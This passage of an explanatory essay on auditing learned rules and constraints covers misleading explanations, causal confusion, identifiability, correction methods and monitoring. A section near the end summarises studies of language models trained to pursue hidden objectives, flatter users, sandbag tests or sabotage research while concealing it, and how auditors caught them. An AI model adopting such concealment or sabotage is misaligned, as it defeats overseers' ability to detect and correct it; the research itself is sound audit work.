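- how often the best model without the objectionable features disagrees with the original, counted twice
- how much fidelity is lost by explaining that second model with acceptable features only

If the total is no more than the disagreement an auditor will tolerate, there is a misleading explanation that the auditor would accept. With errors of 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the total is 3.5%, so an auditor who accepts 95% fidelity can be fooled. The theorem assumes that people judge an explanation by its fidelity and the features it mentions. This is a crude model of an auditor, but the students behaved much like it.

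Nobody has to intend the deception. An ordinary search for short, accurate rules may return the credit-history rule, because both rules score the same.

Letting people ask questions may help. Six of the law students used a tool that could show, for example, how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the classifier. The test was very small, but the result makes sense because asking about race draws attention to the missing feature.

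### Reasons written by language models

A language model that judges answers can also write out its reasons, and an auditor may assume these show how it reached its judgments. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) separates plausibility (whether a reason sounds right) from faithfulness (which includes whether the model's computation supports it). Training on the text alone can't enforce faithfulness because, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, a reward model receives only the text and can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards.

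Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, the two summaries said the same thing in different words, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older method, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless ones. The models' explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. It is hard to say by how much. If the reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 are the average distances that the paper defines, two explanations of the same verdict were less alike than unrelated texts usually are.

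The results for verdicts are clearer. The models first judged the summaries under swapped labels, then changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time when the researchers revealed the correct labels. The summaries had not changed, so an explanation that discussed only their quality left out what had changed the verdict. Asking the models to consider set criteria hardly helped. Making them write down quoted evidence first, then score and rank from those notes alone, reduced the changes to 5–22%. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

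A reward model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), someone says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the kind answer to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the kind answer uses bullet points. *R-Align* also compares two reward models with almost the same accuracy, using Gemini 3 Pro to check how many of each model's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation.

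| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Mismatched reasons, Qwen3-14B | Mismatched reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each reward model to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but answer quality improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Bad reasons may not have caused the collapse, since the two reward models differ in other ways too. The measure also favours Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations, checked the matches, and had the fewest mismatches of any model tested. Still, the written reasons gave a warning of the collapse that accuracy did not.

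A reason can differ from the reference and still be good. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the reference and checks whether the stated evidence is true, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether it is enough to justify the verdict. For the last check, suppose accuracy counts for 60% of the decision and style for 40%, with each comparison scored from −1 to 1. The reasons show that answer A leads on accuracy by at least 0.5 but don't mention style. In the worst case, A scores −1 on style and its overall lead is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the reasons don't yet justify choosing A.

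These checks show whether an argument is sound, but not whether it produced the verdict. A judge that always picks the longer answer and then writes a good case for it could pass every check. Finding out what drives the verdict requires changing only the suspected cause, as Tapwal and colleagues did with the labels.

Readers can't be relied on to notice the difference. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a model's answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems they were unlikely to be able to solve. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw eight problems. The shares of wrong answers accepted in the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

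| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Reasoning and one-sided arguments both raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that these persuade people without informing them. But accepting a wrong answer is the error an auditor most needs to avoid, and only arguments both for and against an answer made people noticeably less likely to do so. The groups were small, so even that difference may be due to chance.

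*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models persuaded people of false answers to science questions, and found no advantage for models that argued for the truth. People became more careful when they could see how often a model had been wrong, but far from perfectly careful. An auditor who approves a rule before deployment usually has no such record.

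### Running the text that people read

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper, which Lakkaraju and Bastani cite, that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, and one that doesn't will mislead someone. The bail study supports this. The students who saw the actual rules rejected them, which they could do only because the classifier was readable.

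Running the readable rule removes the mismatch between text and system, but the rule can still be unfair. If a court adopted the third explanation as its classifier, the rule wouldn't mention race, and most of the students would presumably approve of it. It would also make the same decision as the original classifier for about 98% of defendants, so whatever was unfair about those decisions would remain.

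A readable model learns from the same data and depends on the same features as an unreadable one. Making the model readable doesn't fix data that fit two rules or a feature with a misleading name.

### Several rules for one set of recordings

Baert's navigation rules showed that when demonstrators break a constraint, the learned rule can be distorted and still look just as tidy. Even flawless demonstrations may not be enough to determine the correct rule.

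Suppose a warehouse moves all its glass, and nothing else, through aisle 3. Every recorded driver slows to 1 metre per second there. The rules "no faster than 1 m/s in aisle 3" and "no faster than 1 m/s with glass on board" both sound reasonable and fit the recordings perfectly. Unlike in the bank example, testing the learned model won't settle which rule is right, because it shows which one the program learned, not which one the drivers followed. Someone has to ask the drivers, or record a trip with glass through another aisle.

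A ban can also be too broad even when no recording contradicts it. The one-class tree, for example, bans places where experts had no reason to go. Zhang and colleagues add simulated behaviour as evidence, but this helps only where breaking the constraint would have earned more reward.

The ambiguity is worse when the reward is unknown too. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) gives the example of a robot that carries an object on a tray and mustn't let it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Suppose we infer from the recordings that tilting lowers the expert's total reward by three points. All three points could come from a constraint, or one could come from the constraint and two from an ordinary preference for smooth movement. The expert would behave the same way in either case. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey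 that this is why most methods assume the reward is known.

Jang and colleagues learn both the task reward and the constraint. People choose the features that the task reward may use, here the positions of the tray and the goal. The method then explains as much of the expert's behaviour as it can with the task reward and treats the rest as the constraint. Tilting ends up in the constraint because people left it out of the task features, a choice that did not come from the recordings. The assumption seems useful, since the method succeeded up to 72% more often in new situations than the next best one, but an auditor still needs to know that people made it.

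### What would make the answer unique

A reward or constraint is identifiable if the demonstrations leave only one possibility, apart from differences that don't matter. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) works out the conditions for identifying the reward when the constraints are known, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

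One of their examples has just two actions. The expert prefers the second but isn't perfectly consistent, and without a constraint would choose it with probability

$$\frac{e^{g}}{1+e^{g}},$$

where $g$ is how much more reward it brings. The true value of $g$ is 2, which gives 88%. But a safety constraint allows the second action at most 75% of the time, so the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. Any $g$ of about 1.1 or more would produce the same recordings. If someone later lifts the limit, an agent that learned 1.1 will still choose the second action 75% of the time, while one that learned 5 will choose it 99% of the time. The limit hides how much the expert wants what it restricts.

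The paper's main result is that a method must recover the true reward exactly, apart from a constant added everywhere, if the learned reward has to produce the right behaviour even when the effects of actions change slightly and the safety limits change by any amount. Potential shaping, which is harmless in the original environment, is then no longer acceptable. If the reward may be any function of states and actions, demonstrations from one environment can't determine the reward this precisely, except in the trivial case of a single state.

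They can if people restrict the reward to a weighted sum of well-chosen features. A sufficient condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi .$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the features, and the columns of $\Xi$ are the possible shaping terms and the safety costs. The condition means that no combination of features can reproduce shaping or a safety cost. It fails, for example, if closeness to people is both a reward feature and the safety cost. In that case, as long as the safety limit restricts the expert, no number of recordings can show how close the expert would go without it.

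Engineers can check this condition before recording anyone, if they know how actions change the state. Collecting more data can't replace the condition. For ten features scaled to at most 1, the paper's formula guarantees near-optimal behaviour (within 0.1, with 95% confidence) from about 19,000 recordings, but only in the environment where the recordings were made. These results assume the constraints are known, so they don't certify a constraint learned from a known reward, but they do show what kind of argument an auditor could ask for.

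### The brake light

In the best-known example of a misleading pattern in demonstrations, two identical networks learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tell it, both networks fit the recordings well, but on the road only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in symbols:

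$$P(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))\ll 1 .$$

The "do" means someone switches the light on by hand. Seeing the light on is very good evidence that the driver is braking, but switching it on doesn't make anyone brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the hazard on the road makes the driver brake, and the light comes on as a result.

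Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal the error, because the light and the braking go together there too. It can even favour the worse driver. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a driving simulator in which one network also saw the car's recent path. It predicted held-out recordings better than the network without that history, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. (The number of collisions varied a lot between runs.)

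These networks learned policies, not constraints, and the policy "brake only if the brake light is on" wouldn't fool anyone if it were written out. But the constraint "never hold your speed while the brake light is on" fits the same recordings and might fool people. It sounds cautious and every expert obeys it, but it doesn't protect anyone, because it allows the car to drive on when a pedestrian steps out and the light is off. To expose the problem, an auditor only has to imagine two scenes, one with the light on and an empty road, the other with the light off and a pedestrian ahead, and compare what the rule requires in each with what a good driver would do.

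The same error occurs in rewards learned from choices. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned rewards were based on the wrong causes, even with many comparisons.

When there are many features, auditors need help finding the right scenes. De Haan and colleagues train one network to imitate the expert with any subset of its inputs switched off, so it contains a policy for every guess about which inputs matter, which is more than a million policies for 20 features. They then find the situations where these policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.

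### Right for the car in the recordings

The speed-limit formula was wrong for distances outside its data, and testing it at extreme distances was enough to reveal the error. That check fails when the change is in something the rule doesn't include as a variable.

The learned constraint that Qadri and colleagues analysed marks where failure becomes unavoidable, which depends on the expert's vehicle. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so the rule learned from it for that speed is to stay more than 10 metres from any tree ahead. A truck that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres, so if it is travelling at 10 m/s and is 15 metres from a tree, it obeys the rule but is certain to hit the tree.

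Qadri and colleagues show that an agent avoids this if it plans far enough ahead to foresee that it would break the rule later. A truck that checks the rule only against its current position lacks this protection. Conversely, a rule learned from the truck makes the car keep twice the distance it needs. In their simulations, the region learned from a sluggish vehicle was visibly larger than the one learned from an agile vehicle, even though the round obstacle was the same.

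The rule contains only distance and speed, so an auditor can't tell from its wording that the number 10 depends on the brakes of the demonstrators' vehicle. The auditor has to ask what that vehicle was and then work out the stopping distance for the vehicle that will run the rule. Qadri and colleagues also suggest collecting recordings from vehicles that handle differently and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. Those states should closely match the obstacle itself.

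### What the words refer to

A language model guessed the label "ethical considerations" for a feature that responded to polite closing lines. Names that people give features can also mislead, even when the data are accurate.

In the bail data, "risky" covers both defendants who fled and defendants who committed a new crime. A judge who reads the rule "if the defendant has missed a court date before, then risky" may think the defendant is a danger to the public, but the pattern could come entirely from people who failed to return to court. For them, a reminder or a travel ban might make more sense than jail.

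The data also include only defendants judges had released. Nobody knows what the others would have done, so the rule is least reliable for the kind of defendant judges used to jail. The asthma rule had a similar flaw, since it came from patients doctors had already treated.

Neither problem is visible in the rule. An auditor can find the first by reading what each of twenty defendants marked "risky" did. To find the second, the auditor has to ask who is missing from the data.

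## Correcting the rules and deciding whether to deploy

Once an auditor has worked out why a rule is wrong, someone has to change what the system does by editing the rule, relabeling the data, recording new demonstrations, or asking people a few well-chosen questions.

In the warehouse example, every driver slows to 1 metre per second in aisle 3 because of the glass, but the program might learn a speed limit for the aisle. An auditor who knows about the glass can edit the rule so that it applies to carts carrying glass. This is quick and exact, but it leaves the recordings unchanged, so a program retrained on them may well learn the aisle rule again. Movva and colleagues instead changed the data by relabelling it, swapping the winners and losers of a thousand comparisons. Relabelling wouldn't help in the warehouse, because the drivers really did slow down and no label is wrong. A new demonstration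 with glass in another aisle would distinguish the two rules, and so would asking the drivers whether an empty cart may do 2 metres per second in aisle 3.

All of these except the direct edit require the program to learn again. The auditor then has to read the new rule in full, since fixing one error can introduce another.

An edit also has to change the rules that the system runs. Changing the asthma weight in the pneumonia project's logistic regression would have corrected the model. If the researchers had crossed the asthma rule off a list that only described the neural network, the network would have kept rating people with asthma as low-risk. The list would have looked better to a doctor but described the network less accurately. To correct the network's behavior, an engineer has to replace the network with the edited rule, or retrain it and then test it on cases where the old and new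 rules give different predictions.

### A robot that names the feature it is unsure about

New demonstrations help only if people know what to demonstrate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at widely varying distances. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop, or perhaps they were too busy with the cup. The paper's model of a demonstrator shows why the recordings can't settle this:

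$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is one movement of the arm, and $\phi_i(\tau)$ is its value on feature $i$, such as distance from the laptop. The weight $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. The formula contains only the product of these two, so if $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits any number of demonstrations equally well.

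The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide what counts as a lot, it simulates demonstrators who care about a feature and others who don't, and checks which group the real demonstrations resemble. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks the person for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it relies mainly on the new ones for that feature and mainly on the old ones for the rest.

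Twelve people, six women and six men with moderate experience of robots, tried this with a real arm. The researchers told them all four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. Everyone went through three conditions in varying order. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the neglected feature. Each condition had two tasks, and people gave three demonstrations per task. The robot neglected distance to a person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other.

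The researchers measured how much the reward changed after the program learned from the new demonstrations. They used the true reward to score the movements that the learned reward rated highest, on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores across the test movements.

| What came before the demonstrations | How the program weighted them | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | all features equally | −0.018 |
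| Robot's own attempt | all features equally | −0.016 |
| Name of the neglected feature | mainly the named feature | +0.021 |
| Name of the neglected feature | all features equally | −0.017 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than the other two conditions, though the gain of 0.021 is small. The last row matters more for an auditor. Without the special weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation were no more useful than the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation therefore helped mostly because it gave the program grounds to assume what people were paying attention to, and there is little evidence that it improved the demonstrations themselves.

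People who heard the name of a feature did let the other features vary more in their demonstrations, which suggests that they followed the instruction. But they didn't agree on what it meant. Some showed the robot a safe working distance from the laptop, and others moved as far away from it as they could. On average, they kept almost the same distance as in the other conditions. A more specific request, such as "show me how close is too close", might have avoided this.

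Participants who watched the robot's own attempt often misidentified what was wrong with it. Even so, five of the twelve liked watching the attempt best, and another five preferred the explanation. Workload didn't differ significantly across conditions.

### Questions instead of demonstrations

Guiding a robot arm is hard work, and people who neglected a feature the first time may neglect it again. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot show two movements and ask which one the person prefers. To choose better questions, they correct the program's starting estimate of the reward. The program keeps what it learned about features the demonstrations covered well, discards its estimates for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce its remaining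 uncertainty most. If the data already make clear that people want the cup upright, a question about a tilted cup adds almost no information, while comparing two routes at different distances from the laptop can add much more.

In simulations, the corrected estimate beat the usual method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

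The user study had four conditions: neither this better estimate nor an explanation, only the estimate, only an explanation, and both. Twelve people (nine women, two men and one who preferred not to say) went through all four. In each condition, they answered ten questions about each of two simulated coffee tasks, or 80 questions per person in total. With an explanation, participants were told which feature had been neglected and asked to focus on it. All the original demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, so everyone started from the same flawed reward.

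Both changes significantly improved the reward recovered after ten questions, and each helped more when combined with the other. The paper's comparisons use a standardised effect, the average gain over the "neither" condition divided by how much that gain varied between participants.

| Condition | Standardised gain over "neither" |
|---|---|
| Better starting estimate only | 1.36 |
| Explanation only | 1.55 |
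| Both | 5.84 |

The two single changes did not differ significantly. The 5.84 is very large for such studies, but it mainly reflects how consistent the gain was across people. A tiny gain that everyone shared would produce just as high a value.

The study doesn't fully separate the effect of explanations from the effect of better questions. As the paper describes the method, naming a feature also makes the program treat each answer as a judgment about that feature alone. This changes which pairs of movements it asks about, because two movements equally far from the laptop could no longer teach it anything. Part of the benefit credited to the explanation may therefore come from the questions and from how the program interpreted the answers. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to show it to only some people and keep everything else the same.

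People found questions easier to answer when they came with explanations, and their workload was about 17 on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 without explanations. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others. The simulations suggest this concern was justified, because with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions and then reduced the reward. Answers about the laptop alone make the program more confident that distance from it matters, but they don't show how much it matters compared with spilled coffee.

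In both user studies, the researchers supplied the correct neglected feature. An auditor could supply it instead. For example, an auditor who sees that the CartPole tree has no boundary for the cart's position knows to ask about position next. But the studies don't show what happens when a person gets a question about the wrong feature. In the simulations, a wrong diagnosis made the program discard a good estimate, and the program needed extra answers to recover.

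### Planting errors to test the auditors

All four corrections start from an error that somebody noticed. To find out how many errors auditors miss, an organisation needs some errors whose location it already knows. It can plant them as follows:

1. Someone who won't take part in the audit produces wrong rules. Training on doctored recordings works better than writing fakes by hand, because fakes may stand out by their style, while Baert's distorted rules did not.
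2. The organiser mixes these with the learned rules and doesn't tell the auditors how many there are or what is wrong with them.
3. The auditors keep or reject each rule and write down a reason and how confident they are.
4. The organiser counts the planted rules that auditors rejected for the right reason. Then the organiser investigates every learned rule that they rejected, since it may be a genuine error and not a false alarm.
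5. The organiser removes all the planted rules before the system runs.

Suppose the auditors catch 12 of 20 planted rules, which is 60%, and also reject three learned rules that turn out to be wrong. If genuine errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 3 / 0.6 = 5 genuine errors, so about two are still among the approved rules. That estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted rules, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. It is also probably too optimistic, because the remaining genuine errors are likely to be harder to catch.

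Keeping the type of error secret also matters. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) observes that explanations have often helped people find misleading patterns they already suspected, but seem less helpful for finding unexpected ones. An earlier experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained an image classifier on pictures with all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of bamboo, and the classifier learned to recognise the backgrounds. People who saw maps of which pixels mattered gave a normal model suitable ratings but did not convincingly reject this one.

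### Language models with planted faults

The best-known blind audit of a language model works on the same principle, although the auditors have no list of rules to go through. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how reward is assigned, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions another 2025 audit, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

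Four teams are too few to give a reliable catch rate, and nobody can repeat an audit with people who already know the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use AI auditors, which can begin each audit with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that one AI auditor uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor questions a model, then submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best extra tool, in which another language model writes many different openings and the audited model continues them as plain text.

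The auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents that described it, and others from conversations that displayed it. All of them were then trained not to confess to it, by a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination (documents and weaker training) and 22.2% with the hardest (conversations and stronger training). A catch rate therefore applies to errors like the planted ones, and an organisation that plants only easy errors will overestimate how well its auditors perform.

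Good evidence didn't always lead to a correct diagnosis either. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and auditors that had a summary describing exactly this mistook it for sycophancy. Another tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. With that tool, the success rate fell to 22.3%.

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, and auditors aren't penalized for nine wrong guesses, so the benchmark measures misses but not false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and left two harmless. A human researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs from an automated auditor's output, and he classified all five models correctly.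 He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

Catching three out of three is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an auditor who catches only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. The researchers stress that the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three models. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but these were lost among roughly 2,100 conversations per model. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. An auditor who receives only a summary of test results should ask for the worst cases.

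### Judging cases instead of formulas

People are often bad at judging rules, so some tools let them judge specific cases instead. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) used one such tool, STL Debugger, while writing formulas for dangerous situations on motorways. It takes a formula in signal temporal logic and generates a run that satisfies it. For an early version of their formula for danger, it generated a run with two vehicles much too far apart to affect each other. Although the researchers know logic well, they needed this example to see that the formula was too loose.

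A generated run may be harmless by luck, so an auditor should ask for a specific kind of bad case. For example, the robot must stay two squares from red for the first 20 steps and reach the goal within 30. If the auditor asks only for a run that obeys this rule, the result may be a perfectly good path. Asking for a run that obeys the rule and also touches red has to produce an example, such as the collision at step 25, or show that none exists.

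The same trick shows what an edit has done. The tool can look for a run that satisfies

$$\varphi_{\text{before}}\wedge\neg\varphi_{\text{after}},$$

meaning one that the old formula accepts and the new one doesn't. Swapping the two formulas finds runs that only the new one accepts. In the warehouse, these would include an empty cart that goes fast in aisle 3, as intended. If they also included a cart with glass that goes fast anywhere, the edit would be wrong.

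When several rules fit the data, a tool can choose cases where they give different results. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called PICK that does this. PICK starts with several candidate rules, usually from a language model, and shows a person two cases at a time. The person accepts or rejects each case, and PICK normally drops a candidate after two judgments against it. If no candidate survives, the person learns that something is wrong with the candidates or with their own idea of the rule.

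The researchers tested PICK on text patterns, such as those for valid dates, and on policies for who may see or change a file. In each group, 50 paid online participants either chose from a list of candidates or judged cases without seeing the list.

| Task | Correct after reading the candidates | Correct after judging cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 84% |
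| Dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 64% |

The difference was statistically significant in four of the seven tasks. A third group, which could see the candidates while judging cases, did about as well as the group that couldn't. In the policy tasks, people who judged cases were also more likely to reject all the candidates. Rejecting them all is inconvenient, but safer than approving a policy that is slightly wrong.

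The results for temporal logic are harder to interpret. People who were not assumed to know it reached the right formula 56% of the time with PICK, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. But the trained people had to write the formula themselves, which is probably harder.

Even with PICK, between 16% and 42% of people got each text or policy task wrong. The method also assumes that people know the right answer for each case, which is reasonable for a date but less so for a robot movement nobody has seen before.

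### Monitors

Reimann and colleagues checked their formulas against recorded trips from the highD motorway data. An extended set of formulas matched 96.1% of the trips in which danger arose, compared with 74.2% for the first set. There were no false alarms, but none were possible, because every rule included the formula used to label trips as dangerous. An error in that formula would therefore not have lowered the score.

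A monitor can also run alongside the system and stop it. It helps if the monitor computes a margin as well as whether the rule holds. If the rule is "always stay more than 2 metres from people" and the distances so far are 3.5, 2.8 and 2.2 metres, the margins are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Braking when the margin falls to 0.5 leaves some time to prevent a violation, which has already happened by the time the margin reaches zero.

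Some rules cannot be monitored this way. If a robot must "eventually return to the charger", a monitor cannot detect a violation while the robot is running, because it could still return later. The rule needs a deadline before a monitor can report a violation.

A monitor that checks only the learned rule will also share the rule's mistakes. For the asthma rule, a useful monitor would have checked something the rule didn't define, such as how many of the patients sent home came back within a week.

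### Five wrong rules and a second auditor

Suppose that a system has five wrong rules, and that an auditor catches each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance of catching all five is

$$0.6^5\approx 0.08,$$

or 8%. On average, two wrong rules remain.

A second auditor helps if the system drops every rule that either auditor rejects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given wrong rule with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one catches it with probability 0.84. The chance of catching all five wrong rules is then 0.84⁵, or 42%. If the second auditor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 8%.

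The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each wrong rule has a 20% chance of fooling every auditor, and each auditor independently catches 75% of the rest. Each auditor still catches 60% of wrong rules overall, but adding auditors helps much less than it would if all their misses were independent.

| Auditors | Independent mistakes | A fifth of wrong rules fool everyone | Identical mistakes |
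|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 42% | 24% | 8% |
| 3 | 72% | 30% | 8% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, adding auditors can't raise the figure above 33%, which is the chance that none of the five rules fools everybody. We should expect auditors to share some mistakes. When Prasad and colleagues asked 50 people to choose a pattern for strings of a's and b's, 39 failed, and 19 of those picked the same wrong candidate, which looked right but rejected strings of odd length.

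If each reader also rejects a fifth of the good rules, five independent readers would together throw out two thirds of them. An objection should therefore lead to a test of the rule before anyone deletes it. It also seems better for the second auditor to use a different method than to read the same page. One person could read the rules while another judges generated cases without seeing the text. The human auditor went back to the individual conversations and so found the saboteurs that the automated report had missed.

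The record for a deployment decision should let someone who wasn't there check the reasoning. At a minimum, it should contain:

- the exact rule or network that will run, and, if auditors read a description of it, the description's fidelity and the inputs used to measure it
- where the training data came from, and the conditions they don't cover
- how many planted errors of each kind the auditors caught, and how many good rules they rejected
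- every genuine error they found, the correction, and the cases that show what the correction changed
- each auditor's verdict and confidence, written down before they saw anyone else's
- what the monitor checks, what happens when it raises an alarm, and who can switch the system off

The catch rate of 60% and the three genuine errors found in this record would indicate that about two wrong rules remain. That might be acceptable for a slow warehouse robot in a fenced area, where a wrong rule wastes time and someone can correct it the next day. For a robot that works among people, it is a reason to keep testing, unless the record also shows that none of the remaining rules could cause serious harm if wrong.
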